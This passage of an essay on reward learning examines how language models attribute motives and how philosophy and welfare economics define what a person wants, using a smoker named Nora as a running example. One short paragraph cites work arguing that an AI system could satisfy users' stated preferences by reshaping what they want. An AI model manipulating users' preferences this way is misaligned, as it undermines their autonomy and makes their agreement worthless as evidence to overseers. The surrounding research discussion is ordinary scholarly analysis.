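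Even a model that predicts the right choice may be wrong about what the chooser cares about. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, up to GPT 5.4, on choices between a cheap and an expensive version of a product. The researchers described the purchase as either a treat or a routine errand, in several ways. All 12 models chose the expensive version more often for a treat, as people do. According to the economic theory the researchers used, people do this because they care more about quality and less about price when treating themselves. The researchers could test this in ten models by varying price and quality separately. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes, and 12% showed the opposite of both.

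The difference would matter to a shop assistant, because a customer who cares more about quality might want to hear about an even better jam, while one who has merely stopped worrying about money might not. Sun and colleagues took the human pattern from theory and earlier studies, so some of the mismatch could come from the theory.

### Talent, luck and motives

Language models also explain behaviour, and the explanation affects the inferred reward. A reward learner that attributes a student's failed exam to bad luck learns little about what the student wants, but one that attributes it to a lack of effort may conclude that the student didn't much care about passing.

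Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested whether such explanations depend on who the person is. They gave three models short stories of success and failure in ten areas of life, changed the person's name and stated identity, and measured the probability of four explanations: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, and luck. The score was

d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

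A positive d means the model mainly credits or blames the person. The score varied with gender, race, religion and nationality, so a reward learner that relied on these explanations could infer that people in different groups want different things even when they behave the same way.

Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed. The models cited effort or ability more often for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups. They also often attributed the failures of Germans and French people, as well as Koreans, to the people themselves. The models differed from each other too, which makes it hard to say that all language models have absorbed the same bias from human text. The smallest mostly cited difficulty and luck, while the two larger ones tended to cite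 effort and ability.

Some models may make the opposite mistake to correspondence bias. Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, describe a post that shared a link to shelter for horses during a wildfire. Llama 3 classified the author as seeking help. When the researchers prompted it to consider the author's goal first, it correctly classified the author as offering help. They conclude that three open models give too little weight to personal causes. Part of their evidence is weak because they asked the models which kind of cause matters more for the task, and a model's answer may not describe how it interprets a post.

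Other results look more like AI systems inheriting human habits of judgement. People will judge on statistical grounds that somebody is more likely to be a man, then condemn another person for making the same judgement. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports the same inconsistency in language models.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, September 2026) shows why a model that agrees with people's verdicts may not share their assumptions. In the study's story, a physician discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales, and the study compared their ratings with those of two groups of people. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the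 physician reported the fraud, with 125 people in the human sample.

| Rating | People | Lowest and highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

All five models agreed with people that reporting the fraud reflected well on the physician. Unlike people, they also saw a greater wish to help others in a physician who spoke up. People suspected such a physician of more hostility towards a colleague, but most of the models did not. In four of the five models, a hostile motive counted less against the physician's character than it did for people. That last comparison is less certain, because many of the models' ratings were clustered near the top of the scale.

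These motives lead to different predictions. Suppose the physician later discovers a harmless breach of the rules. Someone with a strong sense of duty would probably report it, while someone who mainly wants to help others would have less reason to.

It is therefore risky to assume that a language model faithfully copies folk psychology. A model might inherit people's errors, or it might fail to reproduce assumptions that people get right. Comparing its explanations with people's can reveal assumptions it failed to reproduce, but finding an error it shares with them requires comparing its explanations with what somebody really wanted. Wu and Dreher couldn't make the second comparison because their physician was fictional, so we don't know whether the people or the models were closer to the truth.

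### The error in the reward

None of these studies measured the error in a learned reward. To measure it, researchers would have to give a language model's assumptions to a reward learner, let it infer what someone wants, and compare the result with a known reward function. They could use simulated people with known biases, as Chan and colleagues did, or real people pursuing an assigned goal. The system by Gelpí and colleagues would be natural to test because its language model already estimates how likely someone who wants a given thing is to take each action.

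We can't tell from the results on gambles how large that error would be. If people pick the worse gamble because of random slips, GPT-4o's mistake resembles an overestimate of β, which does much less harm when data are plentiful. If they instead consistently prefer a certain payment, more data won't help. A learner that assumes people follow expected value will infer that somebody who always takes $450 over a 50% chance of $1,000 would rather have less money.

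## Whether human judgement is the standard or only an instrument

Wu and Dreher's physician is fictional, but philosophers disagree about what makes a judgement of even a real person's motives correct. The question is unavoidable in reward learning, because observers can be wrong about a motive only if something other than their own verdict makes them wrong.

Suppose Nora smokes every day and says she wants to quit. Her sister thinks she means it but keeps giving in to cravings. A colleague thinks she's happy to smoke and only says she wants to quit because people expect it. An AI assistant that does Nora's shopping has to decide whether to suggest cigarettes.

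### Desire as the best interpretation

On the interpretive view, what a person wants is, roughly, whatever the best interpretation of them describes them as wanting. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what would have happened in other circumstances. From these facts we have to work out what he believes and wants, and what his words mean.

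Lewis relies on several principles to do this. We follow the *principle of charity* by attributing to Karl the beliefs and desires we would have had in his place, and the *rationalisation principle* by looking for beliefs and desires that make sense of what he does. Lewis prefers to start with Karl's behaviour and life history before interpreting what he says. For Nora, that means looking at the packets she has bought and thrown away before interpreting her remark about quitting.

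Donald Davidson's 1973 paper on the problem, also titled "Radical Interpretation", starts from speech. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, explain that his interpreter first finds out which sentences a speaker holds true in which circumstances, without knowing what the sentences mean. If people accept a sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means that it's raining, but only if they're usually right about the weather. Davidson therefore treats charity, the assumption that people are usually right, as part of the method rather than a bias. Without that assumption, nobody could tell that Nora's remark was about quitting.

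Charity doesn't require us to agree with the colleague, though. Davidson explains an action by a *primary reason*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson* describes as a belief paired with a desire. Nora lights a cigarette because she wants to feel calmer and believes it will help, but she can also want to quit.

In *True Believers*, Dennett compares two views of what it is to have a belief. It might be like having a virus, which is an objective fact about what is inside a person, or like having style or talent, which depends partly on the observer's interests. Dennett thinks beliefs are objective, but that we can see them only through the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them.

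If the interpretive view is right, some assumptions behind inverse planning are part of what "want" means, rather than guesses about people that might turn out false. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a mirror-image Nora, who behaves exactly like the real one but hates everything she pursues, as a rival hypothesis that fits all the data. An interpretivist would say that anyone who describes Nora this way has misunderstood the word "want", so a machine that ignores the possibility is using the concept correctly.

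This doesn't settle the disagreement between the sister and the colleague. Piers Rawling notes that many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, respect charity and fit the behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson and W. V. Quine held that there can never be a uniquely correct account of what people mean and believe. If two interpretations of Nora were equally good given all the evidence, a learner would have no further fact to discover and would be right to remain undecided.

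### Careless interpretations

Human judges can still be wrong on the interpretive view. The best interpretation has to fit all the evidence, and the colleague has only seen Nora smoking outside the office.

Suppose that people who want to quit but keep giving in smoke on 95% of days, and contented smokers on 99%. If Nora is equally likely to be either, seeing her smoke today lowers the probability that she wants to quit from 50% to 49%. Suppose also that 20% of people who want to quit would pay for a course to help them stop, compared with 1% of contented smokers. If the colleague learns that Nora has paid for one, the probability should rise to 95%. A colleague who was certain after seeing one cigarette made an error by the interpretive view's own standards.

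Correspondence bias can be an error in the same way, even if a thousand observers agree. What someone would write if they could choose a side is part of the evidence about their attitude, and observers who infer too much from an essay arguing an assigned side interpret the writer less well than they could have.

Another check is whether Nora agrees with an explanation after thinking it over. On a calm evening, her sister could show her both explanations and the record of her behaviour, and ask which she thinks is right. Her answer wouldn't be final, since she might be deceiving herself, but it would be better evidence than a remark she made while lighting up.

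*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with this check. It argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems, so a system could satisfy people's stated preferences by changing what they want. If the assistant had spent months telling Nora that smoking suited her, her agreement would be poor evidence that it had understood her in the first place.

The interpretive view has a limit that matters for reward learning. Unlike a realist, an interpretivist has no grounds for calling a judgement an error if everybody would still make it with all the evidence and plenty of time to reflect.

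### Desire as a state inside the person

Realists about desire hold that whether a person wants something depends on a state inside them, just as whether they have an infection does. Folk psychology is a way of estimating that state, and the estimate could be wrong even if everyone agreed on it after careful thought. On this view, human assumptions are an instrument, and engineers should test them against something other than human opinion.

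It's hard to say what the test should be. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an economic model in which drug addicts have a "cold" mode that plans ahead and a "hot" mode that responds automatically to cues. Suppose a scan showed that Nora's brain worked like this, and that her cold mode favoured quitting. Her sister would say that the cold mode shows what Nora wants and that the hot mode causes her lapses. The colleague could reply that the hot mode shows what she wants, while the cold mode reflects what her doctor told her. Both could accept the scan results, so a realist also needs a rule for which inner states count as wants to decide between them, and that rule is a normative assumption.

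### If the brain contains no desires

Churchland (1981) goes further in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He calls our common-sense conception of the mind "a radically false theory" and expects a completed neuroscience to replace both the theory's principles and the mental states it assumes. On this view, the sister and the colleague may both be wrong, because there may be nothing in Nora's brain that corresponds to wanting to quit or wanting to smoke.

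Addiction makes this easier to believe. We use the word "want" both for Nora's urge to reach for the packet and for her resolution to stop smoking. She might reach for it even on days when she doesn't enjoy smoking. The brain processes behind the urge, the resolution and the enjoyment could have little in common.

If Churchland is right, a machine that borrows human assumptions takes on a false theory, and close agreement with human judges only shows that it has copied the theory well. But ordinary reward learning would have a problem too, because a reward function is meant to describe what somebody wants. Christiano's suspicion that it makes no sense to ask what a brain optimises is a milder version of the same worry.

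The eliminative view gives engineers little to work with for now. In a passage that the course notes *PHL471* quote, Churchland answers that our normative concerns would continue but would have to be "reconstituted" in the terms of a mature neuroscience. Nobody can yet do that for Nora, and until somebody can, her sister's theory may still help predict whether she'll turn up to the course, even if it's false.

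### Welfare from inconsistent choices

Economists face a similar problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Suppose Nora's shopping always arrives at breakfast. She leaves cigarettes out when she orders the evening before, but includes them when she orders in the morning.

*Beyond revealed preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a criterion that never overrules people's choices. Roughly, a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if they never choose y when x is available. This can rank Nora's usual brand above one she never buys. But she chooses cigarettes at one time of day and rejects them at another, so the criterion can't rank smoking against not smoking. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim counts it as an advantage that this approach needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. But without such assumptions, the assistant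 has no answer about Nora's smoking.

To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices that people make when they can't properly attend to information, process it or carry out their decisions. If craving impairs Nora in the morning, we should discard the morning orders and conclude that she is better off without cigarettes. But if she can't imagine after dinner how strong the craving will be at breakfast, the evening orders are suspect. We can't tell from her orders alone which ones to discard.

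Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), argue that choices can't determine welfare even if people are perfectly rational, because the options they have may affect how they feel. The table applies the argument to two smokers, with invented numbers for how well off each would be.

| | Smokes when the shop sells cigarettes | Abstains when the shop sells cigarettes | The shop sells none |
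|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted smoker | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Contented smoker | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two people smoke whenever they can, but only one of them does it out of temptation. Only that person would be better off if the shop stopped selling cigarettes. Asking them both to vote on it might not reveal which one that is. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that someone may refuse to give up an option because doing so would mean admitting weakness, even though they would be happier without it.

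They conclude that economists always need assumptions beyond what choices reveal, and that with reasonable assumptions, choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences. In their example, someone sees a coin land heads three times, then chooses a bet that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails over one that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. With a fair coin, the chosen bet is worth $102.50 on average and the other $105. After three tails, the person makes the opposite error, and with no earlier flips they take the better bet. If we assume they want money and don't care how coins land, they must believe a different result is "due".

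We can then use this false belief to interpret other choices. After three heads, the person prefers 4 apples for heads and 4 oranges for tails to 5 oranges for heads and 5 apples for tails. An observer who assumed accurate beliefs would be puzzled, since the rejected gamble offers the same chance of each fruit and more of it. But someone who expects tails is mainly choosing 4 oranges over 5 apples, so they must like oranges more. Reddy and colleagues used the same strategy when they learned people's beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

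The strategy works best when the mistake is about a fact. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that 16-year-olds may become addicted to tobacco because they underestimate how addiction will affect them. They cite an experiment in which heroin addicts priced a future dose of a substitute drug. Addicts who were craving a dose offered more than those who had recently had one, although the future situation was the same for both groups. This result is also a reason to doubt Nora's evening orders.

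If Nora began smoking because she expected to be able to stop easily, starting was probably a mistake. The cigarette she smokes today is harder to classify. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes mistakes as actions people wouldn't take if they could fully assess the consequences. If Nora knows exactly what smoking does to her and what withdrawal feels like, she might not be making a mistake by this definition, although her sister would still say she was giving in.

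### A rational agent inside Nora

Infante and colleagues object to *preference purification*, the attempt to recover the preferences people would have acted on if they had made no mistakes. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that there is no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cake when it's at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. To find out what Joe really prefers, we might ask what he would choose with perfect information, intelligence, attention and self-control. They call the person with these powers SuperReasoner, who is otherwise exactly like Joe. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. But these facts may not determine how much health a given amount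 of pleasure is worth. If they don't, he can take whatever is at the front without making any error. Correcting all of Joe's mistakes might therefore leave no stable preference to find.

The objection also applies to models of people as perfect planners with added biases, like those of Chan and colleagues. Infante and colleagues discuss a method that corrects medical patients' choices for how the patients seem to distort probabilities. People may choose *as if* they thought a 1% risk was larger, but someone who has just read that the risk is 1% would give the right figure if asked. Similarly, a model of a biased planner with a reward function may predict someone's choices well even if no such reward function guides those choices.

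The strength of the objection depends on the case. In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at $3.12, while students who already owned the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. Neither price is obviously the mistaken one. But Infante and colleagues accept that people who overpay for identical electricity are making a mistake. They also concede that a model with two competing systems may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. If Nora is like this, her sister can infer a wish to quit from Nora's attempts, without inventing a rational agent inside her.

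Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by appealing to *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well the person reasons. This defence avoids assuming an inner agent. But Nora could make her attitudes fit together either by quitting or by giving up her wish to quit, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call *regularisation* (unrelated to regularisation in machine learning). Economists could simplify people's inconsistent choices into a usable set of preferences without claiming that people had those preferences all along. An engineer could treat a reward function the same way. It might still be good enough for ordering Nora's groceries, but the engineer couldn't use it to show that she was wrong to buy cigarettes.

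### Values that one number can't represent

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the idea that a single reward function can represent what somebody values. Suppose Nora can't decide between the pleasure of smoking and the health she would gain by quitting. If she valued the two options exactly equally, an extra £10 for quitting would make her prefer to quit. If she still can't decide, she neither prefers one option nor values them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*. A reward function can't represent it, because it gives each option a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A Boltzmann learner that saw her waver would infer that the two options were worth about the same to her, and might then choose for her on the basis of a trivial advantage.

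Rewards that depend only on the current state and action can also fail to capture promises. If Nora has promised her daughter that she'll stop smoking, smoking a cigarette matters in a way it didn't before. The learner will miss this unless its description of the state includes the promise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several separate values, weighs these against each other where possible, and then acts. This seems closer to how Nora might describe her own difficulty, but a more flexible model also allows more explanations of her behaviour. They acknowledge that any representation of preferences has to balance what it can express against how much structure it imposes. They also accept single reward functions for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people are usually willing to trade time against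 comfort.

For the human model, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend *resource rationality*, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. Habits then make sense as a way to avoid planning that takes a lot of effort, and decisions made after longer thought count as better evidence of what people want. The researchers suggest that this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. Resource rationality excludes the mirror-image Nora, but only by assuming that people try to get what they want, which is a form of charity. It also favours the sister's explanation if Nora thought hard about quitting and lights up without thinking. It can't rule out a contented smoker who has thought about her habit and sees no reason to change it.

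Addiction may change what Nora wants as well as how well she acts on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences adapted to an addictive environment are no better informed than the earlier ones. An assistant that just satisfied her current preferences might strengthen the addiction, but one that favoured her earlier preferences would need a reason for doing so.

They therefore propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow a publicly agreed standard of good assistance, instead of satisfying its user's preferences as fully as possible. It would admit uncertainty about what Nora wants and help her make an informed choice. It could also give her values priority over her immediate requests. For example, it might order the cigarettes she asked for and remind her about the course she had paid for.

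People's judgement would help to set that standard, though not simply by majority vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their ratings will almost certainly do harm. The assistant would also still have to interpret Nora's behaviour to learn what her values are before it could give them priority. It couldn't work out from an agreed standard of good assistance whether her sister or her colleague was right.
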